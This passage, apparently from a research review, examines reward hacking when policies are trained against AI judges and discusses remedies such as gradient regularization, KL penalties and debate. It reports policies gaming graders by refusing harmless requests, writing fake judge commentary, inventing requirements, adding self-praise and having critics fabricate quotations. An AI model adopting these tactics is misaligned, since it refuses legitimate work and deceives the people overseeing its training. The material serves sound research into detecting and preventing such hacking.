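of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but with accuracy near zero on the training problems, it probably reflects content that the grader overrates more than better reasoning. The 43% may also be slightly too high, because the paper doesn't report what rephrasing does to the untrained policy's solutions. If it cost them 0.02, as it did on average with the larger Skywork model in the first stage, the share would be 38%.

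### What the earlier stages missed

The order of the two graders reversed between direct search and training. Qwen resisted the direct search completely, while the smaller Skywork model was easy to fool. In training, however, Qwen's score reached its maximum sooner and with lower accuracy. Two graders are too few to show that such reversals are common, but this case shows that a grader can resist a direct search and still be unsafe to train against.

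The search probably failed because of the lowest-step rule. The search could only add text to solutions, so the wrong steps remained and kept the reward low, whereas the policy could leave out those steps along with the rest of the solution. Cutting a solution down to its opening sentence would have been an easy test and would have exposed the flaw, but none of the eight fixed edits did this. A prompt search might well have found the flaw too, since it is easy to ask a model for a one-sentence reply.

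The fixed edits did give a hint, because a grader that often accepts a solution to the wrong question is evidently not checking whether the steps answer the question. The empty introduction exploited the same gap. The first stage was more misleading for Skywork. It suggested that wording barely matters, but wording then accounted for up to 43% of the gain from training. GPT-4o's rewordings probably stayed within ordinary mathematical prose, while training could move towards whatever style scored best. Model size may also have contributed, because the first stage tested the larger Skywork model and training used the smaller one.

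Other experiments have produced both kinds of failure. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained on a supervised process reward model ended up writing empty or extremely short responses, and a policy trained on another grader began correct derivations without finishing them. *PAPO* (2026) used a language model to judge the reasoning, and after 1,000 steps the policy's responses to harder problems were two to three times as long as before. They drifted off topic but remained well formatted, and the policy's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 2.4%. When *VeriGate* (2026) used a process reward model as the only reward, the model's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat.

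### Gradient regularization

Each method so far has applied more pressure than the one before. Pressure can also vary a great deal within reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they trained the same policies against the same judge in three ways.

The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answers to GSM8K problems and scored solutions from 1 to 5 for correctness. The policies also earned some reward for formatting. Without any restraint, the judge's score for the smaller policy rose sharply, while test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had begun to add extra brackets and invented markup tags, so even with a reference answer, this judge was vulnerable to the sort of trivial text that inflates other judges' scores.

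One remedy was a KL penalty. The other, *gradient regularization*, limits how steeply the reward changes around the current weights instead of how far the policy moves. The gradient lists how fast the average reward would change as each weight changes, and its length, written ‖gradient‖, measures the overall steepness. Training then maximizes

average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that a grader's errors tend to be narrow peaks. If a wrong answer gets full marks only because of an odd arrangement of brackets, a small change to it may lose them all, whereas a good answer usually stays good after a small change. The penalty discourages the policy from climbing the steep sides of a narrow peak, but leaves it free to move far from its starting point. In practice, the program calculates the gradient twice, at the current weights and a tiny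 step further along, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter ground.

The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set. In the last two rows, a program that checked the answer replaced the judge.

| Reward | Policy | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
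| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The program rows show that both policies could learn under this set-up, so the judge caused the poor results in the first two rows. The KL penalty substantially improved the larger policy's results but made no clear difference to the smaller one, whose 3.5-point gain is within the variation between runs. Gradient regularization did best in every row but still left the policies 15 and 8 points below their results with the program.

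The comparison between the two remedies isn't quite even. Ackermann and colleagues took both penalty strengths from other experiments without tuning them for this task. But they tried two learning rates with gradient regularization and kept the higher one, while the KL runs used the lower. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run.

With gradient regularization, the smaller policy also did about as well against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did without regularization against a newer 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes. Wang found that better judges tended to be fooled less deeply, but all of Wang's runs used much the same recipe, whereas here changing the recipe helped about as much as using a stronger judge.

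The method is known to miss cases where a grader overrates a broad range of outputs. The reward landscape is flat there, so the penalty could even steer the policy towards those outputs. Tiwari and colleagues describe the exploits they found in the smaller Skywork model as wide, stable peaks, although they varied the text and not the policy's weights. The theory also assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, which is doubtful in arithmetic, where changing one digit, as from 31 to 41, can make a correct answer wrong.

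### How well a KL penalty works as a brake

In theory, the weight of a KL penalty determines how much training will exploit a given flaw in the judge. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the standard result that the ideal policy under a penalty of weight w is the one policy tilting produces at strength 1/w. Suppose the phrase "root cause" earns a summary two extra marks and appears in 10% of summaries before training. With the same judge and the same flaw, its share rises to only 15% when w = 4, but to 45% when w = 1 and 86% when w = 0.5.

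Experiments with real judges have given mixed results on how well a KL penalty works. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way at every penalty weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did not improve gold reward.

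Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05, well inside that range, and it protected their larger policy. The two studies used different judges and tasks, but the same weight may also have had a different effect. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, while Ackermann and colleagues used the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. As the scores in a group become more alike, the reward's influence on training weakens in the variant but not in standard GRPO, so the same penalty restrains the policy more in the variant.

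The KL penalty can also hurt performance. It lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the reward came from the answer-checking program. On a summarization task, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that heavier penalties kept the policy closer to its start but reduced exploration. In an extreme case from Li and colleagues, a tiny network learned single-digit multiplication from a program that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, ordinary training mostly removed the wrong answers and reached 98% accuracy, while a strong KL penalty preserved them and accuracy was 82%.

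### Naming the recipe

The learning rate alone can determine whether a model increasingly exploits a flaw in its grader. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when the same wrong answer worked on every problem, its share of rewarded answers barely changed on average at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose by 60 percentage points at 0.003. Blocking that wrong answer improved accuracy more than blocking an equal number of scattered ones, by 8 points at the lower rate and 38 at the higher. The experiment used a network with about 100,000 weights and a program as the grader, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to language models, but the dependence on learning rate might.

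How step scores enter the reward also matters. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training on a process reward model alone lasted much longer when the reward approximated the lowest step score than when it summed the scores. Hacking still began at step 270, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have missed it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with rewards for both good working habits and the result. The result got worse after update 30 when the weight on habits was fixed. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

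Forecasts based on earlier experiments therefore depend on the training settings. Lyu and colleagues and Wang both trained without a KL penalty, and Wang's learning rate was three times as high. A prompt search has no learning rate or KL penalty, so its result can't show how either would affect training. To be specific enough to test, a forecast that training will exploit a judge should name the policy, the problems, the algorithm, the learning rate, the penalty and the number of steps, and predict, for example, that the exploit will appear in most outputs by step 300. If the developer changes one of those settings, the forecast needs to be made again.

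## Reasoning judges and rubrics in open-ended tasks

In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key to detect when a policy has stopped solving the problems. Essays, advice and most everyday requests have no answer key, so researchers usually measure true quality with another language model. A policy may learn to exploit that model's own flaws, even without training against it.

### A gold judge and its imitators

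In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then training with reinforcement learning.

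Each of these judges then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions but supplied no reward.

Judges without reasoning failed at every size. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to prevent it, because the policies' gold scores kept rising along with their rewards.

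A judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training was a poor predictor of this. The table reports agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
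| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. The larger of the two did worse, so the results probably depended on whether the judge had imitated the gold judge's reasoning.

### High scores for refusing the task

Under the reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests and added text that made the refusal look correct to a judge. The gold judge was already instructed to penalize outputs crafted to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen its instructions made no difference.

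The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. This second Llama policy had learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

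The exploit didn't always transfer this well. Policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach similar benchmark scores, and Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the different starting models.

The exploit probably worked on the gold judge partly because a judge that learns to imitate another's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses. Consistent with this, policies trained against the judge that had learned to reason without imitation got low gold scores, and an unmodified Qwen3 4B judge produced only limited gains. Imitation can't directly explain why the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses.

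### Why a second judge is a weak check

Developers often check an optimized prompt by rescoring its outputs with a second judge, but this can't expose an exploit that works on both judges. Liu and colleagues' policies would have passed this check with gpt-oss-120b as the second judge. The two Llama policies would also have passed with GPT-4.1, the model used to look for hacked prompts in the PrefPO experiment.

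Judges make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy would lead one to expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

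P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each judge has an error rate of p = 0.08 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, more than seven times the 0.64% expected from independent judges. The second judge therefore catches only about 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if the judges were independent.

A weaker judge of a different kind can be better at detecting a leading judge's errors. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones was only 0.07. By the same reasoning, a small judge with 66% accuracy would catch about 55% of a leading judge's errors. But it would also disagree with about a third of the leading judge's correct verdicts, so someone would have to investigate many false alarms.

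More judges help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with answers from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and even their unanimous verdicts were correct only 90.9% of the time.

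Both studies used ordinary inputs, whereas training selects outputs that fool a particular judge. These outputs may depend on that judge's peculiarities and fail to fool others, as most wrong mathematics answers did when Wang tried them on a Llama judge. They may also exploit a weakness that many judges share. The correlations show that shared weaknesses are common, but not how often training produces outputs that exploit them.

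*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version of the check for training runs. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family rescores the policy's outputs, and a growing gap between its scores and the training judge's is the sign of hacking. The paper warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If that judge scored every output half a point too high, the gap would still grow as the policy began to hack. But if an exploit raised both judges' scores equally, the gap would stay the same. People who read some of the highest-scoring outputs, especially after a sudden jump in scores, could still notice that the policy had stopped doing the task.

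### Adding a known bias to a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by adding one known bias to a rubric judge:

proxy reward = clean score + α × b

The clean score is the judge's ordinary rubric score, from 0 to 1. A second copy of the judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so having the feature added 0.5 to the reward. A mediocre response with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature got 1.1, beating a better response that scored 0.9 without it. The clean score served as the gold reward. It differed from two of the researchers' own ratings by 0.095 on average, so it was a reasonable but imperfect measure.

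The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions and instruction-following tasks, with Qwen3.5 27B as the judge. For each type of task, they tested four biases, which favoured particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed structure. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the proxy score had diverged from the clean score and the favoured feature had become common among top-scoring responses. A gap of 0.10 between the two scores, for example, means that 20% of responses were earning the bonus.

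| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing | – | None |
| Medical | Fixed structure | – | None |

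### What made a bias easy to find

The researchers explain the different onsets with the odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If the ratio is above 1, training for quality also makes the feature more common, but if it is below 1, the bonus has to overcome a disadvantage. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so its odds were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones.

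The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Across the six runs with an onset, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The two slowest runs involved self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain why they were slow.

The paper reports that the relationship also held when α was 0.3 or 1, but its figures don't fully support this. When α was 0.3, the fixed structure on instruction tasks had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words on medical questions (0.88 against 0.79), yet hacking began much later (step 316 against 133). The same was true when α was 1 (0.95 against 0.87, and step 262 against 70).

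How often the policy produced the feature at the start of training probably matters too. The added bias rewards the feature almost every time it appears, so its exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' sense, depends mainly on that starting rate. The researchers suspect that training never found two of the biases because the features were rare in those tasks.

Raising the bonus α from 0.3 to 1 brought the onset forward by 47% for the favoured words and by 17% for the fixed structure. This is a smaller effect than one might expect, which may be partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

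### How quickly exploitation spread, and how much harm it did

Once hacking had begun, the feature spread rapidly in every run except the one with the fixed structure, where its share of responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The favoured words on medical questions rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

The researchers then told the untrained policy to include each feature. It succeeded in 100% of attempts with the favoured words, 99% with friendly closings and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the fixed structure. Prompting alone therefore identified the feature that would spread slowly in training. The evidence is only one slow case among four features, but the test needs little enough compute that a developer could run it before training.

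Of the added biases, self-praise took the policy by far the longest to find but did the most damage on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. It scored 44.4 after training with the word bias, 43.2 with the friendly-closing bias, and 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On IFBench, self-praise training lowered the policy's score from 31.7 to 23.7. The same policy's score on Arena-Hard rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored the style the policy had learned, which would be another case of a second judge missing the damage.

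Comparing outputs over time detected more hacked runs than judging them one step at a time. Two monitors that read a sample of outputs and reasoning from separate steps each missed three of the six hacked runs, although one also saw the proxy scores. An agent that compared early and late outputs, without access to the clean scores, detected all six.

### Errors in grading and gaps in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied judges' existing biases. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results using the same rubrics.

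Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, looks at criteria for which a response has just started to get credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 3, 2 and 5 points and the whole panel rejects the last one, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar results to the smaller one.

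Some of these rejected credits would occur without hacking, because a judge's random errors are especially common among verdicts that have just changed. These errors also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The fall in quality on HealthBench is therefore stronger evidence of hacking. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

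The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the two made similar kinds of error. They counted a criterion as met when a response met only part of it, gave credit for claims that a response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Even accurate grading didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. On medical questions, when the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the response from the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original policy's response on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and concision. Its responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

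This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false claims. A second judge with the same rubric would have the same gap, however accurate it was. A developer has to change the criteria as well as the judge model to find the gap.

However, the judges in the comparison without rubrics had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer list with several errors. These instructions may have increased the preference for the original policy. No human experts compared the two sets of responses.

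Two later papers propose ways to fix the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training. *CARE* (2026) updates rubrics during training, because a rubric without obvious loopholes may still fail to cover a behaviour that appears only later.

### What a prompt search might have found

Nobody has run a prompt search against the judges in these three studies, but such a search would probably have found the added biases towards particular words, friendly closings and self-praise. The policy could follow instructions to produce all three, and the optimizer in Wahi's production system found a similar preference for certain terms.

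But the search would not have predicted well when training would find these exploits. The policy followed instructions to praise itself almost as reliably as instructions to add a friendly closing, yet on medical questions training took 460 steps to exploit self-praise and 68 to exploit friendly closings. On instruction tasks, the search would probably have flagged friendly closings, although training never exploited them.

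Mahmoud and colleagues could also have used a prompt search to predict much of what they found. When they put each medical question's rubric in the untrained policy's prompt, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while training with the weak judge never got above 0.38. A single prompt for all questions can't contain every rubric, but it could ask for what most of them reward, such as broad coverage and disclaimers. The resulting answers might well have been longer and less accurate, and a comparison without the rubrics could have revealed this.

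A prompt search would have had more difficulty finding the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because training needed at least 700 steps and the strategy combined several elements. An instruction to refuse harmless requests might have scored badly by itself, and a search that keeps only edits that raise the score would then have discarded it. If the search had found the full strategy, a second judge might have approved the outputs, but anyone who read the prompt would have seen the instruction to refuse harmless requests.

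## A weaker judge training a stronger policy

Researchers caught the exploits described so far by checking the judge against something better, such as an answer key or a stronger model. They lose this check when a policy outperforms everyone who could supervise it. *Scalable oversight* is the search for supervision methods that still work in that situation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the design of training protocols that use rapidly improving AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately.

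A weaker judge training a stronger policy is the central case because many remedies for reward hacking assume a capable judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, making the judge solve each problem before grading it almost stopped it from accepting wrong answers, but this doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Researchers can study the case now by having a small model judge a larger one on tasks with known answers and keeping those answers out of training. Developers may also face it soon, since Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

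### Training against a smaller model

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed frozen. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. Neither model had access to the reference answers, which served as the gold reward.

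Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. If the policy's answers later become more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate rises from 72% to 96%, but the MCC falls to 0.20.

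In the baseline too, reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy had learned to write authoritatively, take mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declare the problem flawed. It also added commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

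One of the published transcripts shows how this worked. In the problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile. This count assumes that letter 9 always remains and is always typed first. But if k of the seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of k + 1 points among them or may already be finished. Adding k + 2 over all 128 choices gives 704. The real judge accepted the policy's solution, which included remarks from "Bob", who could find no flaws, and from "the judge", who found the count correct.

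Bob is the name of the critic in the debate version of the experiment, and no critic took part in this run. But the published instructions for writing solutions mention both Bob and the judge, which probably made the exploit easier for the policy to find. With different instructions, the policy might have found a different exploit first.

Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at winning over the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. Reward from an answer checker was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, prompt search has a good chance of finding these errors, because a single instruction can describe an exploit that works on every question.

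This can happen even when the judge is no weaker than the policy, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* showed with a model that graded itself. Rewarding that model for correct answers instead, with the same data and algorithm, raised accuracy by about 3 points and hardly changed the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it.

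### The debate game

They tested adding *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, and training rewards each for winning. The hope is that a weak judge can settle a narrow dispute even when it couldn't evaluate the whole answer.

In an example from Li and colleagues, one debater claims that a majority of 99 published papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random then has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error. With ten picks the chance is about 95%, and the judge has to check only ten papers. If the first debater had listed just 50 papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Their protocol therefore lets the opponent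 win by showing that an argument is fragile in this way.

Kenton and colleagues used a much simpler game. The policy played two roles, with the same weights but different instructions. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r. About half of each batch trained each role.

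At deployment, the developer uses only the solver's first answer and discards the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the best possible case whatever the facts. On this view, a dishonest critique is acceptable as long as the solver still learns to give correct answers.

### What debate changed

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
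| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)), a gain of only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

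The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

A more serious problem is that the runs differed in more than debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. In the small multiplication experiment described earlier, the learning rate alone determined whether an exploit spread. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from them whether a baseline trained more slowly would also have kept its accuracy for longer.

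Runs with a weakened judge are less open to this objection. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the baseline then hacked the judge faster. Debate with one critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a round in which the solver answered the critique slowed it more. With this rebuttal, held-out accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Both versions were debates, but the rebuttal version devoted only about a third of each batch to first solutions, so slower training could still explain a little of its advantage. The policy was the same throughout, so the faster hacking fits both the capability-gap account and the view that the judge's own ability determines how fast it is hacked.

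Other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The debate results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. But a short limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

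Even with the limit, only some critiques identified real gaps in a solution. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. One version of the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden that instruction. The critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to attack.

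Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. That solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious critiques, and the problem got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that easier problems were part of the reason. The starting policy could already solve most of them, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

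The policy's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training depends on how the judge scores solutions relative to one another. Suppose harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 20%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 5%. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but a correct solution would still receive four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A fall in the judge's reliability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse.

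### Best-of-n as a stand-in for debate training

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, proposed a way to test a debate format without training anything. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), they replace both players' training with best-of-n:

1. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique.
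2. The judge scores each exchange by the probability it assigns to the solution being correct.
3. The critic's side picks the best of m critiques, meaning the one that leaves the solution with the lowest score. The solution's value is its average score under this rule.
4. The solver's side picks the best of n solutions by that value, and the researchers record how often the chosen solution is really correct.

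Raising n strengthens the solver and raising m strengthens the critic, so the researchers can vary the two separately. The full procedure takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question, which is expensive except in comparison with a large training run.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs, and Sonnet answered each one correctly in at most 60% of attempts. Without a critic, stronger selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell, which is overoptimization. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs.

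Optimizing the critic by taking the best of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary critique, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. A stronger critic did help on half of the programming problems, because it was more likely to calculate a concrete input on which the program failed.

A follow-up comment on the post offers an explanation. Most of the critic's benefit came from averaging over many critiques, and little from selecting harsh ones, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8. After three critiques of each, the wrong solution's scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the right one's are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are 0.53 and 0.60, so the right solution already wins, and choosing the harshest critique can't improve on that.

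Arcadia's "unoptimized" critic effectively averages a panel of 50 critiques, which may not be possible in training. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, each solution faced a single critique. A prompted critic might therefore look more adequate in the best-of-n test than it would in training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried critics that weren't trained alongside the solver, and these did no better than the baseline. They concluded that training the two together is essential, which is almost the opposite of what the best-of-n test suggests. Neither result is firm, since Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary runs and the two groups used different models and tasks.

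Arcadia's researchers expect training to differ from their method in several ways. Their method selects an answer to each question separately, so nothing learned on one question carries over to another, while training may favour tricks that work on every question. Nearly all baseline solutions imitated the judge, which is a trick of this kind. Their judge also answers with a single word, although letting it reason first in one check changed little except to improve accuracy when there was no critic. The solver and critic had no hidden reasoning either. Without it, a critic often raises several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge may be discounting its objections.

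### When a critic helps an untrained judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used even less optimization. They took one solution per problem and tested whether a critic helped a weaker judge label it correctly. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer with no critic. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

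| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 |

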